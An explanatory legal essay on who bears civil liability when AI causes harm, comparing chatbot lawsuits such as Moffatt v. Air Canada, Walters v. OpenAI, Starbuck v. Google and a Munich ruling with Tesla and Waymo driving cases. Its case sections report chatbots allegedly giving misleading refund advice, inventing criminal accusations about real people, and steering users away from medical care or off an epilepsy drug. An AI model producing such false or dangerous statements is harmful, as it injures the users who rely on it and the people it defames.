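# Who Is Liable When AI Causes Harm: Chatbots Compared with Tesla and Waymo

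## What civil liability requires, and the two kinds of automated driving

Civil liability is the legal duty to pay for harm to somebody else. Claims over harm caused by artificial intelligence usually involve a vehicle that steers itself and hits somebody, or a chatbot, which is software that answers questions in ordinary language. A chatbot can cause a person to lose money, reputation or life by telling someone something false or dangerous. American courts decide both kinds of claim mainly under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Tort law is largely state law, so the outcome can differ from state to state, and judges developed most of it before language models existed.

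Cars make a useful comparison because courts and regulators have dealt with crashes for far longer than with chatbots, and because two American companies divide the driving between people and software differently. Tesla sells cars whose software steers and brakes while the owner watches the road, though it now also runs some taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with no human driver.

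In a civil case, the injured party (the plaintiff) sues the party it blames (the defendant), nearly always for money. The plaintiff normally has to show only that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases.

### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Negligence* lists four things a plaintiff has to establish: the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care (duty), the defendant fell short of it (breach), and this failure caused (causation) a real loss (damages).

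In the textbook's example, David's car veers and hits Sarah, a pedestrian. At an intersection, Kevin runs into the ambulance taking her to the hospital, and she dies from the second collision. Kevin had neglected his faulty brakes for years because he was short of money. Duty is easy to establish because every driver owes care to other people on the road. Kevin's breach is also easy to establish, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and being poor does not lower that standard. Causation is harder. Sarah would not have been in the ambulance if David had not hit her, but it is debatable whether he should be liable for a death caused by Kevin's faulty brakes.

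Canadian courts mostly use the same four elements, according to UBC Wiki, but some scholars prefer to count five because "cause" combines factual causation and proximate cause. Factual causation is whether the harm would have happened without the breach, and proximate cause is whether the harm is closely enough connected to the breach for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

Duty and causation are harder to establish for chatbots than for cars. It is debatable whether a software company owes a duty of care to its users, or to people those users go on to hurt. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a chatbot and the death of the plaintiff's son, the federal court treated the company as owing a duty if its conduct foreseeably created a risk that it was in a position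 to control. Causation is difficult because a human decision usually comes between the chatbot's words and the harm. A negligence claim also requires damage, so if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the user ignores it, nobody has a case, however careless the company was.

### Strict product liability

Negligence requires proof of careless conduct, but under strict product liability a maker or seller pays for harm from a defective product without such proof. A course outline from NYU Law traces strict product liability to two cases. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), about a new car that veered off the road, a New Jersey court held that a manufacturer who promotes a car impliedly warrants that it is fit for use. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court went further and held the maker of a defective power tool strictly liable.

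The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, wrote the rule into its Restatement (Second) of Torts in 1965. Section 402A, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from an unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took all possible care, and even if the user never bought anything from that seller. The product must reach the user without substantial change. A 1998 revision refers simply to harm to "persons or property", which includes pedestrians.

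A Restatement is a summary of the law and binds no court until that state's courts or legislature adopt it. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) made the point when the revision came out. The vast majority of states have adopted section 402A, and courts have widely taken up the revision's three categories of defect:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as one bad bolt in an otherwise sound truck.
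- A **design defect** is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it.
- **Failure to warn** means that the product lacked adequate instructions or warnings about its risks.

Copies of a program are normally identical, so a plaintiff suing over software will usually allege a defect in its design or warnings. A design is defective under the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and under the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative would have avoided foreseeable harm at acceptable cost. The 1998 revision adopted a version of the risk-utility test, which CALI describes as controversial, partly because it seems to require the plaintiff to propose the alternative. This is difficult for a plaintiff who has never seen the defendant's code.

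All of this applies only to products. McWaters and Stubblefield note that for decades courts treated software as a service and left disputes about it to contract law. Whether a chatbot is a product is still disputed.

### Damages, and who pays them

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings, pain, or the death of a relative. Punitive damages are an additional award to punish serious misconduct, and ordinary carelessness is not enough to justify them. A claim for punitive damages can also change what evidence the jury hears. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed one bystander and severely injured another. The judge refused to strike the punitive claim before trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* predicted that jurors would therefore hear evidence of the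 company's attitude to safety, including public boasts by its chief executive, Elon Musk.

Several parties often share the blame for one injury, and under comparative fault the jury divides it among them by percentage. Suppose the jury values a pedestrian's loss at $1,000,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the driver, 30% to the car's manufacturer and 10% to the pedestrian for stepping out without looking. The pedestrian's award drops to $900,000, and the manufacturer's share of that is $300,000. States differ on whether the manufacturer must also pay the driver's share if the driver cannot. In many states, a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing.

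Several parties may have to pay in an AI case. The developer is the company that builds or trains the system. The deployer is the business that offers it to the public, such as a shop with a support chatbot on its website, and may have bought it ready-made. The user may also be at fault, most obviously a person in the driver's seat of a Tesla. In some states, a vehicle's owner can be liable for what another driver does with it. Any of these parties may have an insurer, which is not at fault but has agreed to pay on their behalf, up to the policy limit.

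According to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026), Tesla plans to start selling its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, to individuals by the end of 2026. It would cost about $30,000, plus about $300 a month for the software. The buyer could not drive the car even in an emergency. Ehsan adds that insurers and courts have not yet decided who pays when a car with no driver crashes. Musk expects Tesla to keep the great majority of the fleet, and Tesla would be both the developer and the owner of those cars.

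Nobody can sue an AI system. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a corporation, that has been given that status by law. Software does not have that status under present law, and it owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless. Legislatures could grant it legal personhood, as they once did for corporations. Until one does, a plaintiff has to look for a company or person behind the system to sue.

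### What a court outcome proves

News reports often describe a company as winning or losing a case when the court has decided very little. Early on, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case based on the pleadings, the written statements of each side's position. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. At this stage in *Garcia*, the court ruled in 2025 that the plaintiff had alleged enough to proceed with several claims, including failure to warn. It did not decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

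Summary judgment comes after the two sides have exchanged evidence, when the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. In *Benavides*, the judge said yes in a 70-page opinion in June 2025. A jury could conclude that Tesla should not have let drivers switch on its Autopilot software on roads it was not built for, or that the company did too little to keep drivers attentive, but the judge left both questions for the jury to decide.

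A jury verdict settles the facts only between the parties to the case, and it may be overturned on appeal. *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* began in 1999, when Tiburicio Ledesma's nearly new pickup hit two parked cars in Austin and its rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma said a manufacturing defect had caused the crash, while Ford said the crash had broken the axle. The jury sided with Ledesma 11–1 and awarded him $215,380, and the court of appeals affirmed. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because of the jury instruction. The trial judge had used the state's standard wording, under which a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Jurors did not have to decide whether the truck departed from Ford's own specifications, so they might have been faulting its design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

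*Ledesma* is an appellate precedent, so lower courts in Texas have to follow it. Courts in other states don't, though they may find it persuasive. The *Garcia* and *Benavides* rulings came from trial courts, so other judges, even on the same court, are free to disagree with them.

A settlement is a contract to end a case, usually without any admission of fault. One Autopilot suit concerned a driver named Huang, who died when his car hit a concrete barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. The suit settled just before trial for an undisclosed amount. Both sides preferred a fixed sum to the risk of a jury verdict, so the settlement is not evidence either way on whether Autopilot was defective.

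### Why a language model can state falsehoods fluently

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further towards answers that human or automated graders score highly. Both stages favour text that resembles a good answer. A real court citation and an invented one have the same format and confident tone, and where the training text covers a subject thinly, the model can produce the invented one just as fluently. Nothing in the basic process checks whether an answer is true before the user reads it. Developers add web search and train models to admit ignorance, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. This matters for liability because a user often cannot tell a false answer from a true one by looking at it.

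### Levels of driving automation

Vehicle engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, using SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* describes the lower levels. At Level 0, the driver steers and brakes, though the car may give warnings or intervene momentarily. A Level 1 feature continuously controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature controls both together, while the driver still monitors the road and must step in immediately when something goes wrong.

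From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is on. A Level 3 system can still require a human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human as a backup, but it works only within set conditions, such as a particular part of a city. A Level 5 system would work anywhere a person could drive.

Liability depends mostly on whether the car is Level 2 or Level 4. With Level 2, or driver assistance, a human is the driver, however little that person is doing. Someone injured by the car can sue the driver for ordinary negligence, and may also claim that the manufacturer's design was defective. With Level 4, or automated driving, nobody in the car is driving. A passenger has no more duty to watch the road than a taxi passenger does, so the injured person has to sue the companies that built, own or operate the vehicle. The levels are engineering definitions and don't determine who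 is legally at fault. In *Benavides*, for example, Tesla had to defend its design before a jury even though the driver had been reaching for his dropped phone on the floor.

EVKX stresses that an automation level describes a feature in a given setting, not a whole vehicle permanently. The same car can therefore have a human driver on one trip and none on the next.

### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Robotaxi

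Tesla has used three names that reports of crashes often run together.

Autopilot is the oldest and most limited of them. It matches the speed of traffic and helps steer within marked lanes on highways, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Rewrites Autopilot Messaging to Sidestep Potential California Sales Ban*. Tesla's instructions warned drivers to use it only on divided, limited-access highways. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla stopped offering it as a standalone product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. But lawsuits over earlier crashes, including *Benavides*, still depend on how it worked.

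Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, changing lanes, making turns and responding to traffic signals. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions at the end of June 2026. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. Tesla's support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, says the owner remains responsible for the car's speed and control whether the software is on or off. Such a notice helps Tesla argue that the driver was at fault, but a court can still find the design defective.

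Before Tesla added "Supervised" to the name, it advertised the product as "Full Self-Driving Capability", with a line about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that this name and "Autopilot" were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already added "Supervised" by then, and it dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing in time to avoid a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The ruling was about advertising and did not determine who pays for any crash. In Europe, Tesla has called the product Tesla Assisted Driving since October 2026, after German objections to the old name (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*,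 2026).

Tesla has promised an unsupervised version for customers' own cars but has not yet released it. On its October earnings call, the company gave 2027 as the date, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

Tesla's Robotaxi ride service uses both driverless cars and cars supervised by a human driver, which the law treats differently. The service opened in Austin in June 2025, and its first rides there without a safety monitor in the car came in January 2026, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported. Three months later, only about a dozen of the 40-odd Austin cars were fully driverless, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). By July, Tesla listed unsupervised service in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida,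 but its Robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area ran on FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver. A passenger in San Francisco therefore had a human driver to sue, while one who ordered the same service in Miami might not. The Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September, is clearly driverless because it has no controls for a driver to use.

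## Loss caused by a chatbot's false statements

A chatbot's false answer can harm the person who acts on it, such as a traveller who buys a ticket because of wrong advice about refunds. It can also harm the person it describes, who may never have used the chatbot. A user who lost money will usually sue for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers loss. A person it falsely describes will sue for defamation, the tort that protects reputation.

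### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*: wrong advice about a refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. When Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, the website's support chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer also linked to a page that contradicted it, which stated that nobody could claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada would not pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

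Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers applied a five-part test from the Supreme Court of Canada. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that it did so negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance resulted in damage.

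The tribunal found in one sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care because it was selling a service to a consumer. There was also little doubt that the chatbot's statement was misleading, given the airline's own webpage and its employee's email.

The reasoning on negligence is thin. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what sort of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no evidence about testing or error rates. The airline mainly argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. A company with good testing records might have a stronger defence, because a false answer does not by itself prove carelessness.

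Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers' paraphrase, although *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) attributes it to the airline. The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been weak even for a human agent, since employers normally answer for what their staff tell customers in the course of the job.

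On reliance, Rivers accepted that Moffatt had believed the chatbot and had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Moffatt applied promptly and followed up by email for months, which supported this finding.

Rivers measured the loss as the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, in effect giving Moffatt the discount the chatbot had promised. An Air Canada agent had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way by telephone, and the airline offered no other figure. The award was C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, and its own line items give C$670.88 rather than C$650.88.

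Other companies could still argue that their contract terms protect them. Air Canada made this argument about its tariff, the contract governing its fares, but the defence failed because the airline never produced the terms. On a mailing list for private-law scholars, Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked what those terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer, which the tribunal did not have to decide.

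Steve Hedley, writing in the same exchange, called *Moffatt* "a low-level decision". It does not bind any court. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The decision is persuasive on the narrow point that a deployer cannot avoid liability by blaming its software. It is less useful for cases about general-purpose chatbots, because it involved a paying customer asking an airline about its own prices.

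### Medical advice from ChatGPT

In 2026, several plaintiffs sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over the chatbot's answers about health. They allege much greater losses than an air fare, but their claims are harder to win.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care, partly by appealing to his faith. Weeks later, a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, nearly killed him. Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. FindLaw reports that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the embolism on immobility from resting in a recliner, as ChatGPT had recommended.

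If resting caused the embolism, Winters must prove that he would not have had one otherwise. If the advice only delayed his treatment, he must prove that earlier treatment would have spared him some of the harm.

The other case concerns Bowen Wan, a Chinese national with epilepsy who lived in Seattle and died in 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on October 27, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the alleged reduction was from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to zero, and no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

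Bodily injury changes which claims are available. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, negligent misrepresentation covers financial loss from information supplied to guide business transactions. Section 311 covers physical harm from false information, and protects both the person who reasonably relied on it and third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. A physically injured person may also be able to claim under strict product liability, which generally excludes purely financial losses like Moffatt's. The Winters and Wan suits both include product claims, but it is disputed whether ChatGPT is a product. Older cases about dangerous books and faulty flight charts raised a similar question.

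Professional licensing creates problems for both sides. Winters' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said that a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and is no substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*. Malpractice law compares a doctor's work with that of competent doctors, and normally requires a doctor-patient relationship. OpenAI's reply therefore helps its defence against a malpractice claim, but with it OpenAI also concedes that ChatGPT has no licence.

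Plaintiffs have based claims on that missing licence. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine illegally. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports a similar allegation in a May 2026 suit over a fatal mixture of alcohol, Xanax and the herbal drug kratom. The argument appeals to plaintiffs because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant's breach of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent.

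The plaintiffs would first have to persuade a court that running a chatbot counts as practising medicine, and then connect the missing licence to the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not itself show negligence, and that she had to prove the treatment was unskilful. New York's legislature later changed that rule for unlicensed medical practice, but the case shows why the licensing claim may help the plaintiffs less than it seems to, since they would probably still need a doctor to testify that the advice was bad.

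The third difference from *Moffatt* is the lack of a paid relationship. Many people use ChatGPT for free, and even subscribers are not buying medical treatment from OpenAI, so a court cannot find a duty as easily as Rivers did. But payment is not essential, because American tort law has long required reasonable care from people who volunteer to help someone and thereby put that person's safety at risk. According to its comments, section 311 also covers people who are not professionals but who give information to further their own interests and should realise that somebody's safety may depend on it. A company that gives away a chatbot to attract subscribers arguably fits that description.

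Reasonable reliance will probably be the harder element to prove. Moffatt asked the company that set the rule, whereas someone changing a prescription knows they could ask a doctor or pharmacist. The plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT, unlike a general health website, responds to a person's own symptoms in detail and in a very confident tone. Even if a jury accepts that argument, it may assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the award.

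### What a person must prove in a defamation case

A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has no claim for misrepresentation, because they did not rely on the statement. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), from the Delaware Superior Court, lists the elements under Delaware law: the statement was defamatory, it reached a third party, it referred to the plaintiff, the third party understood that it was defamatory, and the plaintiff suffered injury.

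The second element, which lawyers call publication, requires only one reader other than the person the statement is about, so it is not met when someone asks a chatbot about himself and no one else sees the answer.

American plaintiffs must also prove fault, and the degree of fault depends on who they are. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require spite. Private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974).

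Actual malice is awkward to apply to a language model. A plaintiff suing an organisation must trace it to the people responsible for the publication, but nobody at a chatbot company normally reads an answer before the user does. The plaintiff can argue that the company knew its model sometimes invents things, as Mark Walters did unsuccessfully, or that it knew about the particular falsehood because somebody had complained.

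### Why OpenAI won *Walters*

Walters hosts a nationally syndicated American radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of defrauding the group and embezzling its money. He was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either. Riehl soon found that the summary was false and did not publish it.

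Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI for three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT's information might be wrong, the ABA Journal reported, and he had asked for the summary repeatedly. ChatGPT had also answered at one point that it could not open the link he gave it.

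OpenAI also won because Walters had not proved fault. He argued that it was at fault for releasing a tool that it knew could make things up. The judge rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable for every such error, and Walters did not contradict the OpenAI expert who testified about the company's efforts to reduce them. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, was pleased with the result but had two concerns. The judge's reference to industry standards could make future cases expensive, because the parties would have to argue about what those standards are. The judge also implied that taking steps against false answers always rules out actual malice. That seems too broad, since a company could work hard on accuracy in general while ignoring a complaint about one person.

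Walters also lost because he could not recover damages. He admitted at his deposition that the output had not harmed him, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI to correct the statement.

The plaintiff's case against OpenAI was very weak. His evidence consisted of one reader who did not believe the statement, and he had lost nothing. Because each of the judge's reasons was enough on its own to support the ruling, it is hard to tell from the order how the same judge would treat a plaintiff who had lost business because people believed a chatbot's answer.

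### Wolf River and Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of false statements in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River's complaint alleges that none of the sources cited in the AI Overviews contained the accusation.

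Wolf River and four of its officers sued in a state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. If the allegations are true, Wolf River has the readers and the financial loss that Walters lacked. It would still have to prove negligence, or actual malice if the court treats it as a public figure. In June 2026, TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* still described Wolf River's account as an allegation, and the case should not be counted as a win for either side.

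Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued Meta and Google. He sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August without a court ruling on Meta's liability, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Google chose to contest his suit, Feiner reported in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

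Starbuck's suit against Google, filed in Delaware in October 2025, seeks $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The 22 statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025, after Google had folded its earlier chatbot, Bard, into its newer product, Gemini. They include invented accusations of rape, a criminal record and the shooting of a man in the leg, and Google does not contend that any of the 22 is true. Google nevertheless responded that his complaints mostly concerned Bard errors it had dealt with in 2023, and Claims Journal (2026) also described the case as one about Bard.

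On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Delaware's standard at this stage is very low, requiring only that the plaintiff's success be possible, not probable. Some of the allegations that met it would be poor evidence at a trial. To show that other people saw the statements, Starbuck relied partly on Google's own AI, which had given a figure of 2,843,917 users when asked. He also cited its output that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google pointed out that Starbuck's complaint otherwise describes the AI as a habitual source of falsehoods. This criticism is fair because a language model normally has no access to usage records or to executives' motives. Judge Adams accepted the allegations for now and said that Google could contest them later.

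Starbuck's written complaints to Google are much stronger evidence. He tagged the company and its executives on social media in 2023 and 2024, and corresponded with an employee. Google's legal department then received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements were made. Walters, by contrast, had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the particular falsehood.

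The court has not seen the letters, however. Starbuck will have to prove that they identified these accusations and reached the people responsible for the AI's answers, and that those people could have acted but did not. He will also have to prove that people actually read the accusations. He says that two people approached him about false claims, but he has not named them, and his lawyer acknowledged that finding them may be a problem.

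The ruling also leaves the largest legal questions undecided. Google assumed for this motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, and it did not invoke Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's information.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court went much further against Google. The Munich I Regional Court issued its judgment, LG München I (2026), on May 28, 2026. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, when users typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). That search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and advised victims on what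 to do.

The accusations came from a mix-up with other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2, first by letter and email and then, after Google said it could not process the email, through its online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

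Google's defence was that it was only running a search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2018 that a search engine usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation of the law, since it cannot check the whole internet and people could not use the internet without it. The Munich judges declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews. They gave several reasons:

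- The overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It was therefore Google's own statement.
- Google could compare the overview with the pages it drew on, without contacting anyone who had written them.
- People can find their way around the internet using ordinary links, so overviews are useful but not essential.
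- The publishers could not sue the linked websites over accusations that those sites had never made. Without a claim against Google, they might have had no remedy.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, remarks that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was unusual. The court held Google liable as the direct source of the statement, rather than as an intermediary that had failed to remove someone else's statement. The court considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only when it received a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained.

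The judges also gave the overview less free-speech protection than a person's opinion would have had. They classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law usually protects strongly, but it rested on false facts. An algorithm had also generated it, so it did not express anyone's conviction, and the court saw it mainly as part of Google's business.

The court granted an interim injunction, and the publishers received no damages. Google must not repeat the listed accusations and faces a fine of up to €250,000, payable to the state, for each violation. It must also pay 80% of the court costs. The court refused to ban a claim about a partnership with a debt-collection company, because the claim was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true and the publishers had not shown it was false. It also refused to ban an accusation that did not appear in either overview.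 Google asked for the order to apply only in Germany, but the court refused, citing EU rules on recognising judgments.

The comparison with *Walters* has limits. A German court can order a defendant to stop a violation without finding fault, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless. Walters had to prove fault because he was suing for damages in the United States. Fault would have mattered in Munich too if the publishers had sought compensation for lost sales, but the judgment does not address whether Google was at fault.

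The ruling was not yet final, and Google said it would appeal, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google described the case as being about narrow, specific errors. An appeal would go to Munich's Higher Regional Court, whose decisions are final in interim proceedings. The Federal Court of Justice could consider the question only if the parties also pursued a full lawsuit.

Schneier and Sanders welcome the ruling. They argue that a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by its staff, and that excusing the same mistakes by AI would reward companies for replacing people. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. This is too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors also defame nobody, but even if only a tiny fraction were harmful, there would be many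 victims. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability might make some AI services unprofitable, which would be a loss to people who find them useful. They also mention a pending suit in Ontario by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender. The suit could give Canada a defamation ruling in addition to *Moffatt*.

### Whether "AI can make mistakes" protects the company

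Most chatbots display a short warning that their answers may be wrong. Its legal effect depends first on who is suing. A user has seen the warning, or at least had the chance to, and may have accepted terms of service that repeat it. A person defamed by the chatbot has not agreed to anything, so against that person the warning can matter only as evidence of how readers understood the answer or of whether the company was careless or reckless.

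A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes makes it less reasonable for users to rely on its answers, but a general warning may not be enough to defeat a claim by users who lost money. Air Canada lost its case even though its chatbot linked to the correct rule, which was arguably more helpful than a general warning. The airline had provided the chatbot to answer customers' questions. A specific instruction, such as "confirm the refund rule on this page before you book", would be a better defence because it would tell customers what to check and when.

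Warnings are weaker protection against claims for bodily injury. The warning "ChatGPT is not a doctor" helps OpenAI argue that Winters and Wan should not have relied on it, but a jury might give the warning less weight if the same chatbot then produced a dosage schedule. In product liability, a warning does not necessarily excuse a dangerous design if the developer could reasonably have made a safer one, such as a chatbot that declines to plan withdrawal from an epilepsy drug. California law does not enforce contracts, including terms of service, that excuse a party from responsibility for breaking the law, which gives plaintiffs another reason to plead unlicensed medical practice. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence.

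A company's advertising can also undercut its warnings. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). If Florida proves this, private plaintiffs can argue that users had good reason to discount the warnings.

In defamation, *Walters* is the strongest decision in favour of disclaimers as a defence, but it does not establish that a disclaimer alone is enough. The judge considered the warnings together with everything else that Riehl knew, and Riehl had not believed the answer. Wolf River's customers allegedly believed the answers they saw and cancelled their contracts. Hedging also gives little protection under traditional defamation law, where a person who repeats a damaging rumour is usually liable even after adding that it may not be true.

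In *Starbuck*, Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person could have relied on the answers and were evidence against malice. Judge Adams would not consider the warnings yet because she had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck saw them. Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Google cannot win merely by pointing to a sceptical reader like Riehl. The judge also noted that Google had cited no authority on how a disclaimer would affect a claim of deliberate falsehood.

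The Munich court was the least sympathetic. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that liability for a statement does not normally disappear because users could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that overviews would lose much of their value if everyone had to check every link. On a narrow reading, a prominent warning might still prevent liability, because the court found that the text of these overviews gave no hint that they might be unreliable. But the headline comparison suggests that a general warning would not have protected Google.

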